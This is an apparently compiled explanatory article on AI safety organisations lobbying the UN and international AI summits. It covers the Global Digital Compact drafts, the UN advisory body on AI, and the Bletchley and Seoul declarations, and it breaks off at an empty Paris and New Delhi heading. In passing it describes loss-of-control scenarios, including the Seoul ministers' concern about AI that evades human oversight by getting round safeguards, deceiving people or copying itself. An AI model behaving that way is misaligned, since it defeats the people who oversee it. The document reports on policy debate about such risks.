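# AI safety organisations at the United Nations and the existential-risk framing in AI diplomacy

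## The UN forums, the groups that lobby them and the words they use

Since about 2021, a few non-profits have tried to persuade the United Nations, and the governments at international AI summits, that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The main ones are the Future of Life Institute, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, The Future Society, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), ControlAI and PauseAI. All six are AI safety organisations, meaning non-profits whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. They lobby, in the neutral sense of trying to shape official texts, agendas and appointments, and their methods range from written submissions to private meetings with ambassadors.

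Their work raises the unsettled question of whether a warning about human extinction can become the basis of an agreement among some 190 states. Most of these states build no frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and many want a share of the technology more than they want limits on it. The United States and China lead in building frontier AI, and each holds a veto in the UN Security Council. Much therefore depends on which UN body acts and whether its decisions are binding.

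### What each UN body can do about AI

The General Assembly seats all 193 member states, with one vote each. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, it may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to states or the Security Council, except on disputes the Council is already handling. That includes matters of peace and security. The Council has "primary" responsibility for these, but the International Court of Justice has held that this responsibility is not exclusive, as United Nations University's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) notes. The Assembly could therefore pass a resolution on AI and extinction, though states would not have to obey it.

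General Assembly resolutions are binding only within the UN, on its budget and on the bodies below the Assembly. E-International Relations' *Why Have Resolutions of the UN General Assembly* discusses the old criticism that this makes the Assembly a "talking shop" whose decisions settle at the lowest common denominator. But the Assembly can also create institutions, as it did in 2025 with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and it can open treaty negotiations. In December 2016 it voted to start talks on a ban on nuclear weapons, and 122 states had agreed on a treaty by July 2017. That treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty negotiated the same way would also not bind any state that chose to stay out.

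Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that every member state must carry out under Article 25 of the Charter, the subject of the law article *Binding or Not?* (2024). The United Kingdom, the United States, France, Russia and China are permanent members, and the Assembly elects the other ten. A decision of substance needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so a binding decision on frontier AI would require at least the acquiescence of the United States, China and Russia. Meetings and speeches in the Council chamber are far easier to obtain but create no obligations for states.

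The Secretary-General cannot bind any state. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, he may bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security. He can also commission reports, appoint advisers and put proposals to member states. These powers make his office useful to lobbying groups, because UN officials often write the paper that diplomats start from.

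### From zero draft to adoption

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, in September 2024. The process was fairly typical, and outsiders had a chance to influence it at most stages.

The Global Digital Compact began with an open call for written submissions. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, responded in 2023 with *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*. The institute first held three workshops with diplomats, international civil servants, academics and companies. Its staff then read what other organisations had submitted by the end of January 2023 and drafted a text meant to be "maximally complementary" to theirs. *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* focused on the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Its requests were modest: scholarships for experts from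 poorer countries, an international forum for AI auditors modelled on one at the International Atomic Energy Agency, shared reporting of AI incidents, and safety standards that work across borders.

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia then ran the negotiation as co-facilitators. In April 2024 they issued a zero draft, a first full text that no state had yet endorsed. They revised it repeatedly as delegations asked for additions and deletions. Non-governmental groups could speak at consultations, but only states could negotiate the wording. A group that wanted to add or keep a phrase needed a friendly mission (a country's embassy to the UN, in New York or Geneva) whose diplomats would argue for the phrase as their own.

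Near the end of negotiations, the co-facilitators use what diplomats call the silence procedure, in which they circulate a text and treat it as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. States objected to the Compact, and more revisions followed before the Assembly adopted it by consensus, that is, without a vote. Consensus lets a determined objector block or weaken a text, so the wording a group wants must be acceptable even to the least sympathetic delegation. Groups also benefit from early access, because a phrase already in the zero draft stays unless someone challenges it, whereas adding one in the last revision requires everyone's assent at once.

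CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding appeal of late 2025, set out a diplomatic plan for 2026. Twelve Nobel laureates had already signed CeSIA's call for red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would prohibit outright. Its staff would meet missions in New York and Geneva in January to look for a willing government to act as "champion state", organise an event at the AI summit in Delhi in February, approach the G7 under its French presidency in June, hold a public consultation around the UN's Global Dialogue in July, and aim for a General Assembly resolution in September. The budget included two or three diplomatic trips and paid advice from professional UN lobbyists. CeSIA said that without a champion state it could not pursue the ambitious part of the plan and would turn to harmonising AI companies' risk thresholds instead.

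The appeal also defines seven levels of success. Level six is a UN resolution or G7 statement that mentions red lines, which would only be a recommendation. Level seven, the highest, is a UN resolution that starts negotiations, the route that led to the nuclear ban treaty, with all its limits. Press coverage of UN resolutions tends to miss the difference between recommending something and starting negotiations on it.

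Groups also seek influence less directly, through conferences, briefings and expert posts. In April 2024 the Future of Life Institute took part in two conferences on autonomous weapons, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). At the first, in Freetown, West African states agreed on a common position in favour of a treaty. The other, in Vienna, drew more than 1,000 participants and representatives of 144 states. The institute also wrote a diplomat's guide to the subject, which it says participants at the General Assembly widely welcomed. Good briefings are useful to small delegations with long agendas. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, is an AI expert for the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and a colleague belongs to a UNESCO expert network on women and AI ethics. Such posts let a group's people present their views before a text is drafted.

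### The groups and their money

The Future of Life Institute spends far more than the other five groups whose budgets are known. Founded in 2014, it describes its mission as steering powerful technology away from "extreme large-scale risks". It does policy work, publicity and grantmaking. In 2024 it funded six designs of global institutions for advanced AI, including a "CERN for AI" and a Global AGI Agency (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with human-level ability in every area). It also published an open letter on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics with The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. Nearly 4,000 people signed the letter.

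The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names two funders: Elon Musk, who paid for its first research grants, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, whose large gift in 2021 serves partly as an endowment. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor, sits on the board. The institute accepts no money from Big Tech or from companies that seek to build AGI. It put its 2024 spending at about $17 million. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to its *Financial Statements*, which its auditors signed in June 2026. One donor supplied 99 per cent of that year's revenue, and $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute says that it "continually aims to diversify its funding", but it did not do so in 2025. Critics dispute these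 groups' legitimacy partly because they depend on a few rich donors.

The Simon Institute is much smaller and works almost entirely inside the multilateral system. *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* records a two-year grant of $1,461,194 from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The Future Society, which has advised decision-makers since 2014, takes a similar insider approach. It describes itself as an independent non-profit that helps governments deal with "technological, catastrophic, and political risks from powerful AI", and it brings officials and specialists together each year at the Athens Roundtable. Anoush Tatevossian of The Future Society, a former UN staff member, is among CeSIA's advisers and partners.

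EffiSciences, a French association, set up CeSIA in Paris in May 2024. CeSIA began with training courses for future AI safety researchers before it moved into diplomacy. It writes in *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* that its goal for 2026 and 2027 is to build the institutions that could replace companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. In late 2025, it appealed on the charity-funding site Manifund for at least $150,000 to cover the first half of 2026 until institutional funding came through. CeSIA also said in the appeal that it had consulted like-minded organisations active at the UN and that they had declined to work on red lines.

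Two of the six groups, ControlAI and PauseAI, work mostly outside the UN. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and begins its case with the risk of extinction. It approaches national legislators first, and says it has briefed more than 300 of them in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024 and that over 100 British lawmakers support its campaign. Its home page names no funders. PauseAI is a protest movement with volunteer chapters in more than fifteen countries. It wants a binding treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. Its international arm, PauseAI Global, has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024. The foundation's official purpose, according to its *Legal Information*, is to "mitigate the most catastrophic risks of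 AI". PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. The international organisation says it has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, while the Future of Life Institute spent almost ten times as much on marketing and communications in 2025 alone.

AI companies also talk about safety at summits, but they sell the technology, and their relations with the safety groups vary. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the first edition, in 2024, a panel of experts examined six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and judged that those aiming for AGI lacked adequate strategies for keeping it under human control. CeSIA seeks support from the more cautious firms by arguing that common thresholds would protect them from less careful competitors. Some people have ties to both sides. Musk funded the institute's first grants and later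 founded xAI, one of the six companies in the Index. Dan Hendrycks, whose endorsement ControlAI prints, directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI.

Human-rights and digital-rights groups start from harms that people already suffer. The European AI & Society Fund, for example, worked with 17 funding partners to support 60 organisations, more than half of them focused on social and environmental justice, according to its *Annual report 2025*. The work it supported included lawsuits, exposing Big Tech's hold on the AI market and documenting harm to marginalised communities. These groups' concerns can overlap with those of AI safety organisations. The Simon Institute's 2023 submission discussed bias, surveillance and inequality in the same paragraph as the loss of human control, and argued that all of them come from the same lack of accountability and of tools for understanding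 what AI models do.

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2025/26 student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, includes a survey of experts. Respondents ranked companies lowest of all the actors in AI governance. They considered academics and civil society organisations the most trustworthy, but thought they lacked the means to shape outcomes. The survey counted rights groups as well as AI safety organisations as civil society, so it doesn't show how much respondents trusted AI safety organisations in particular.

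### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Much of the argument at the UN is about vocabulary, and three terms in particular are easy to run together.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. ControlAI's central claim, for example, is that a superintelligence built anywhere in the world could kill everyone. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that need not threaten humanity's survival, as when a chatbot gives a terrorist working instructions for a toxin and thousands of people die. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, such as software that runs a national power grid and keeps overriding its operators.

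Loss of control describes how something goes wrong, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how severe the harm is. The grid software might cause a week of disruption, a catastrophe or, in the scenario that worries these groups most, harm from which nobody recovers. Ebner and colleagues use "catastrophic" more broadly, for harms that are severe, irreversible or globally disruptive, and count loss of control as one kind of catastrophic risk, alongside warfare, attacks on infrastructure and large-scale disinformation. The experts in the survey ranked military use of AI as the most severe risk overall, which the AI safety organisations might not have chosen.

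Groups choose their terms partly for tactical reasons. The Simon Institute's submission warns that AI "could undermine human control over critical infrastructure" and does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". A diplomat can accept a sentence about human control without believing that AI could cause extinction, so the milder phrase has a better chance of getting into a consensus text. But when states agree to such a phrase, their agreement is only weak evidence that they share the fear of extinction behind it.

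### Evidence of influence

Groups that depend on donations have an incentive to claim influence, and many do. The Future of Life Institute writes that it "helped shape" the European Union's AI Act. CeSIA's appeal quotes Jérôme Barbier, a specialist in UN processes, who gives its approach "a significant chance of success" if the resources are available. The same document lists him among its advisers and partners. These claims may be true, but they are not independent. A claim of influence on a UN text needs better evidence, which comes in three grades.

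The weakest evidence of a group's influence is its presence at an event. In an appeal for funds in *AMA*, Elmore reports that a member of PauseAI US attended the activist days at the UN's Summit of the Future. This shows that he could get in, but hundreds of other organisations also attend such events, and most do not affect the outcome.

Matching wording, where a group asks for something and the phrase or proposal then appears in the adopted text, is better evidence. But the wording may have come from elsewhere, because twenty organisations may have asked for the same thing, or a government may have wanted it all along. The submission from the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, included capacity-building for poorer countries, but developing countries hardly needed the institute to suggest it. An unusual proposal that appears in one submission and then in the draft is much stronger evidence,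 so the date of the match and the rarity of the phrase matter more than the number of matches.

The strongest grade is credit, where a government or an official says that the group made a difference. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the secretariat of the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, thanks Robert Trager of Oxford University, who also works for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It calls his team's advice "invaluable" in putting together the ITU's AI Governance Dialogue. The report also has a section on "AGI, Existential Risk, and Social Resilience", but the thanks don't show that Trager's team influenced that section, because they are for help with a conference programme. Officials are also generous in acknowledgements, and states did not negotiate the secretariat's report.

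## The Global Digital Compact and the UN advisory body on AI, 2021–2024

A September 2021 report by Secretary-General António Guterres brought the idea of existential risk into UN reform. Three years later, world leaders used the word "existential" in the opening lines of the Pact for the Future, which they adopted together with the Global Digital Compact. The Compact's passages on AI contain neither "existential" nor "catastrophic".

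### The digital roadmap and Our Common Agenda

UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024) traces the Compact to a panel on digital cooperation, which reported in 2019, and a roadmap that Guterres issued in 2020. In the discussions that led to the roadmap, the Future of Life Institute served with France and Finland as a "co-champion" of the panel's recommendation on AI. In the roadmap, Guterres promised an advisory body on AI, which he set up in 2023. The UN's invitation gave the institute more access than attending a conference would have, but it does not show that the institute influenced the roadmap. The roadmap's passages on AI dealt mainly with the exclusion of poorer countries, weak coordination and officials' lack of skills, none of which was a concern peculiar to the institute.

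In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a reform plan that member states had requested on the United Nations' 75th anniversary, Guterres wrote that technological advances, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to humans had created "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks". He wanted a better definition of these risks, but thought that governments should act before they agreed on one. He proposed a global risk report every five years and an Emergency Platform, a temporary gathering of leaders that a large enough crisis would trigger automatically, whatever its cause. For future generations, he proposed a declaration, a special envoy, a Futures Lab and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a dormant UN organ that once supervised territories on their way to independence.

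Guterres discussed AI under digital policy, suggesting that a Global Digital Compact could promote regulation to keep it "aligned with shared global values". His list of possible extreme events, a few pages later, does not name AI but ends with "technological or scientific developments gone awry". He also planned a Summit of the Future with separate tracks for digital technology, major risks and future generations. Diplomats kept to this division, so the negotiations on the AI text did not cover extreme risks.

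Among researchers of existential risk, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has the best-documented claim to have influenced *Our Common Agenda*. The UN listed his book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020), among the report's sources in its *Acknowledgments and selected references*, but noted that inclusion was not endorsement. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by finm and ab (2021), the UN had asked Ord to contribute as an outside expert. Guterres made two points that Ord had stressed, that "future generations" does not just mean young people and that institutions should prepare for risks worse than COVID-19.

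The invitation, the listed source and the two matching ideas are together strong evidence of influence, almost as strong as an official acknowledgement. The evidence is stronger for the vocabulary of existential risk than for the concern with future generations, which had older advocates. The UN's source list also includes a 1997 UNESCO declaration and a report on future generations by an earlier Secretary-General. Both finm and ab thought the word "aligned", AI safety researchers' term for systems that act on human values, might be a coincidence. They also complained that Guterres had called large-scale disinformation an "existential risk to humanity", a much looser use of the term than Ord's. They were pleased with the report overall but doubted that the General Assembly would adopt its main proposals.

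### The Simon Institute's argument

In its 2023 submission to the Compact, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance argued that nobody can reliably align foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI systems, with human values because of how they are made. Developers "grow" these models with human feedback rather than designing them in detail. The models gain abilities as developers add computing power, but nobody can predict which abilities, and even the engineers do not know how a model reaches its conclusions. The institute called for more research on interpretability, meaning tools that show people what happens inside a model.

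The institute claimed that present harms and the loss of human control have common causes. This was good diplomacy because it gave human-rights groups and AI safety organisations something to ask for together, but it is weaker as analysis. Interpretability tools might help an auditor find out why a model discriminates, but a government can track dissidents with a model it fully understands.

The argument about accountability is more convincing. A handful of large corporations build the most advanced models, and the institute pointed out that a single country can hardly regulate them. A court also cannot easily assign liability for a decision that nobody can explain. The institute tied safety to development as well, borrowing the idea of "risk-informed development" from the UN Development Programme. It argued that well-aligned AI could do a great deal for poorer countries, and that development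 could in turn reduce some of the technology's harms. Most UN members are developing countries, so a submission about danger alone would have had few natural supporters.

### How the AI text changed

By UNCTAD's count, the UN received more than 400 contributions to the Compact on behalf of over 6,000 entities. The co-facilitators, Sweden and Zambia, presented a zero draft on 5 April 2024. States planned to begin their first reading on 12 April and resume it in early May, with a meeting for outside groups on 24 April, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024). Outside groups could therefore comment before the first revision.

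The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) offered AI safety organisations more than any later version. Its AI section began by stating that the "pace and power" of emerging technologies were creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown". It proposed a scientific panel to give early warning when necessary, and a yearly dialogue that would include experts from governments' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The co-facilitators then changed these provisions in three revisions.

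| Draft (2024) | Scientific panel | Dialogue | Money for AI in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Reports every six months; early warning | Yearly, with AI safety institutes and other experts | Fund with a $100 million target |
| First revision, 15 May | Reports at no fixed interval; no early warning | "Contact group" of officials responsible for AI safety and governance | Fund with $100 million |
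| Second revision, 26 June | Yearly reports on impacts and risks | Yearly, among member states | Fund with no stated amount |
| Third revision, 11 July | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities; no reporting schedule | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Financing options for the Assembly to consider |

In the first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, the co-facilitators removed the AI panel's six-monthly reports and its ability to raise the alarm between them. For groups that worry about sudden jumps in AI ability, this was the most important loss, because such early warning might have been of some use in an emergency. The co-facilitators put more weight on safety elsewhere in the revision, asking the panel to help develop "mitigation measures" and the officials in the contact group to exchange good practices on AI safety. Digital Watch's *Revised version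 of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) lists the change from dialogue to contact group among the key ones. The second revision dropped both the mitigation measures and the exchange of safety practices.

Successive drafts also dropped a commitment on common safety rules. In the first two revisions, states would have supported "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), which the co-facilitators put under the silence procedure, committed them only to sharing best practices and promoting "common understanding". The drafts also weakened their description of the UN's role in AI governance, from "central" in the zero draft to "vital", then "critical", and finally "important".

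The language on human oversight, by contrast, was strengthened during the negotiations. The zero draft's AI section did not mention human oversight, which is the closest thing in the Compact to a safeguard against loss of control. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), states promised to promote "robust human oversight of AI systems", and ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* shows that the phrase survived into the adopted text. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) found lighter language in some places and stronger language in others. The German Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* puts more emphasis on the losses and describes a text that became "increasingly vague" for the sake of consensus, which is accurate for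 the language on AI safety standards.

The sentence about "new risks for humanity" also stayed in the text, but by June it had moved to the preamble, where it covered emerging technologies in general. The adopted *Global Digital Compact* describes some of these risks as "not yet fully known". The phrase "risks for humanity" was broad enough that delegations worried about extinction and delegations worried about job losses or deepfakes could both accept it. States also limited the whole Compact to the "non-military domain", which excluded the use of AI in war, the risk that experts in the Geneva survey ranked as most severe.

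Several other changes favoured developing countries. The first revision added a call for the "full and equal participation of all countries" in AI governance. The second particularly emphasised developing countries and called for wider access to open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. Open models give countries without their own AI companies a low-cost way to start using AI. Some AI safety organisations also consider them dangerous, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Developing countries did less well on funding, as the $100 million fund was replaced by a request to study financing options. The co-facilitators did not mark in the published drafts which delegation had asked for each change, so these texts do not show whether the United States, China or another delegation had the safety standards removed.

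### The fate of the Simon Institute's recommendations

The institute's first recommendation was to build AI expertise within the UN system. It proposed scholarships to bring experts from poorer countries to AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, and it wanted the planned Futures Lab to hire people who forecast AI's abilities and harms. The Compact's drafts include neither proposal, though they contain general language on training programmes and capacity-building, which developing countries wanted anyway.

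The institute's second proposal was a multilateral forum for the organisations that audit advanced AI systems, most of which are in the United States and Britain. It was the most unusual of the institute's proposals and would have been the easiest to trace, but no draft included it. The co-facilitators did ask technology companies for "auditable public reports", but that passage was about online safety.

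The institute's third recommendation, on incident reporting, called for common standards for companies and states, special attention to poorer countries, where incidents often go unreported, and protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. The Compact's AI section has nothing comparable. The reporting mechanisms in the Compact are for complaints about abuse on social media.

Only the fourth recommendation, on interoperable safety standards, has a clear counterpart. The institute had suggested that bodies such as ISO, the international standards organisation, develop standards that work across borders without being identical. In the third revision, states called on standards organisations to promote "interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". This is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because standards bodies and their member governments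 routinely use the word "interoperable".

Human oversight is a second possible match, since the institute had warned about the loss of human control. But UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which the co-facilitators cited in every draft, had already called for it. The submission does not mention the Compact's two new AI institutions, the scientific panel and the global dialogue. On this evidence, the institute took part in the process competently but had no identifiable influence on the AI text.

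### Adoption, the Pact and the Declaration

More than ten states broke the silence procedure on the Compact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). At the opening of the summit on 22 September 2024, Russia, supported by Iran, North Korea, Syria and others, proposed an amendment against intervention in national sovereignty. The amendment would also have given priority to talks between governments and in effect reduced the role of civil society, as UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reported. It failed, and the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future without a vote, with the Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations as annexes.

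The United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) shows that 193 states can accept the word "existential". In the second paragraph of the version that the General Assembly's president submitted, heads of state and government declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The wording is firmer than in another version, in which humanity faced "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". But this declaration is about the world in general and does not mention AI, so a government could agree to it with climate change or nuclear war in mind, and many probably did.

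States were more cautious about Guterres's institutions. They did not create the automatic Emergency Platform he had proposed in 2021, but asked him to work out with them how such platforms might operate. They did agree to his proposal for a declaration on future generations. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, written by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, explains that the Declaration contains principles and commitments to protect today's young people and those who will be born over the next century. The paper's main criticism is that nobody had yet tried to reconcile the Declaration with the Compact.

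That complaint is the most useful part of their brief for judging what Ord and his colleagues achieved. By late 2024 the UN had a Pact that mentioned existential risk, a Declaration about future generations and a Compact about AI, all adopted on the same morning. No sentence in them connected the three subjects. An AI safety organisation could cite each document in its support, but none commits a state to do anything about extinction from AI.

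### The High-level Advisory Body on AI

Guterres appointed his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired it. One member was Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and sits on the Future of Life Institute's board. Membership gave him more influence than attending an event would have, because the members wrote the report themselves. But he was only one of many members, and readers of a joint report cannot tell who argued for which sentence.

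The members published an interim report in December 2023 and invited comments. One reply came from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, a research centre with a strong interest in existential risk. The philosopher Bradford Saad wrote the reply, *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, with help from Andreas Mogensen and Jeff Sebo, and he says Ord was among those who discussed it with them or gave feedback. A submission of this kind is the weakest grade of evidence, but it does show that Ord's circle followed the UN's work from the 2021 report into the AI process.

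The advisory body seems to have influenced the Compact. Its interim report listed the tasks that international institutions should perform, starting with regular assessment of AI's future directions and implications. Five months later, in the first revision of the Compact, states were to "assess the future directions and implications of AI". Such a close match in an official process, with the report coming first, is good evidence of influence. The report also listed incident reporting and emergency response, but the Compact included neither.

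The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared three days before the summit, too late to change the Compact. It sorted risks by who or what is vulnerable to them, not by severity, and so avoided a verdict on whether extinction should come first. It also included a survey of about 350 AI experts in nearly 70 countries. Damage to the integrity of information, the use of AI by states in armed conflict and growing inequality worried the most respondents. The survey covered harms over the next 18 months, so it does not support the fear of extinction and is only weak evidence against it. Someone who expects superintelligence in ten years could give the same answers as someone who thinks it impossible.

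The members of the UN advisory body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. They thought states might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. For now, they proposed lighter measures, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

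Some experts wanted at least a modest form of verification sooner. Before the Assembly adopted the Compact, Thorsten Jelinek of the Hertie School in Berlin told The Irish Times that it was "utopian" to expect regulation based on risk categories to protect people from "a ubiquitous, highly capable AI". He suggested what he called a minimal approach, similar to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Rival powers would keep their AI models secret but tell each other what the models could do, so that neither side was taken by surprise.

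In *Summit of the Future Demonstration*, PauseAI's New York chapter invited people to UN headquarters on 22 and 23 September to support the Compact and to demand an international pause before AI reached "superhuman levels". The organisers mistakenly believed that the UN was about to vote on *Governing AI for Humanity*, and they hoped to persuade the "few influential individuals" behind it to enforce AI safety. The report was advice to the Secretary-General, and the advisory body that wrote it had no power to enforce anything. The Compact did not provide for a pause either. The invitation does not show that anyone came, so it falls below even the lowest grade of evidence.

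## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, 2023–2026

In November 2023, less than a year before the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "catastrophic" harm from AI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had invited them to a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, all outside the UN. None of the declarations is binding.

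| Summit | Signatories | United States, China and Britain | On severe harm | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | United States and Britain | "Severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons | AI that can "evade human oversight" |
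| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first | China | Nothing | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations at first | All three | Nothing | Nothing |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Sunak's government announced the summit in June 2023 and limited it to the most capable models and the danger that people would misuse them or lose control of them. About two weeks before it opened, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he was pressing other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". He got most of what he wanted, as participants recognised in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from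 the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

The participants also mentioned "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", plainly using "alignment" as AI safety researchers do. They explained the danger much as the Simon Institute had, saying that what the models can do is hard to predict and that nobody fully understands it. China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and three African countries signed alongside the United States and its allies.

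The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction". Its signatories promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies and meet again in 2024.

Ministers went into far more detail in Seoul six months later, and none of the other three summits came closer to what the AI safety organisations wanted. According to the Australian Government's text of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could escape human oversight, for instance by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which the risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

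But neither China nor Brazil was among the 27 countries that endorsed the ministers' statement, so the clearest language on losing control of AI came from a group without one of the two leading AI powers. The day before, the leaders of ten countries and the EU had described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", which allowed later hosts to concentrate on innovation and inclusivity.

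### The dispute over effective altruism in London

Some critics attributed Sunak's interest in catastrophic risk to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of whom regard advanced AI as a leading danger. In 2023 the news site Politico published an article about the movement headed "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* (2023), a forum post from the research group Convergence Analysis, summarises the article as claiming that effective altruists were pushing British policy in the wrong direction. The post's author strongly disagreed with that claim.

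Journalists at The Citizens, a British non-profit, investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce, a £100 million government unit that helped to prepare the summit. Their *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) sets out their findings, which mostly concern careers and grants. Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce's advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a funder of the Simon Institute. Open Philanthropy's former executive director advised Christiano's Alignment Research Centre, which was also one of the government's technical partners. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's first two expert researchers, had helped an AI institute in Montreal to obtain an Open Philanthropy grant. The government department in charge did not answer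 The Citizens' questions about how it handled such conflicts.

These posts gave people close to the movement more access than most lobbyists get. But they do not explain the summit, which the government had announced three months before the taskforce named its advisers. Effective altruists also did not dominate the board. Three of its seven members held senior national-security posts, including the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and such officials would worry about hacking or biological weapons without any influence from effective altruism. The Citizens objected to two other members, Yoshua Bengio and Matt Clifford, over financial ties to Google and to the founders of DeepMind. Companies had their own interest in discussing future dangers, because it could draw attention away from their present conduct.

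The government's vocabulary changed over 2023. A March white paper, which led to the taskforce, mentioned existential risk once, as an example of the unlikely but severe risks that regulators should not ignore. After a later meeting with the heads of AI companies, the government issued a statement, reproduced in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, that listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak quoted a one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety, another partner of the taskforce, had organised that May. He added that people need not lose sleep over the risk.

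That quotation is the best evidence for Politico's claim, because the prime minister used a safety group's words. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the same sentence, so he could have taken it from them. People from the AI safety network advised the government and supplied some of its language, but no published document shows that they, rather than companies or security officials, changed its position, so the record supports only a limited version of the claim. Politico also wrote that effective altruists broadly want to pursue superintelligent AI "at all costs". This does not fit the Future of Life Institute, which sent recommendations for the summit and had called that March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

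Observers disagreed about whether the summit was about existential risk. The plans listed "loss of control" as a subject but did not use the word "existential". Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute took the phrase as a sign that the government was mainly concerned with existential risk. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce* called it a shame that the organisers had left existential risk out, and said the government should state that fear openly.

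Critics also objected that the summit ignored people whom AI was already harming. In *AI Safety Summit*, AlgorithmWatch called the focus on frontier risks disappointing. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had argued that nobody had done in-depth international work solely on the frontier. AlgorithmWatch replied that many well-funded organisations, often with links to technology companies, already worked on it. Computer Weekly reported that experts at the Royal Society made a similar complaint a week before the summit. Gill argued in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* that the prime minister still deserved credit for trying to lead.

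### Paris and New Delhi

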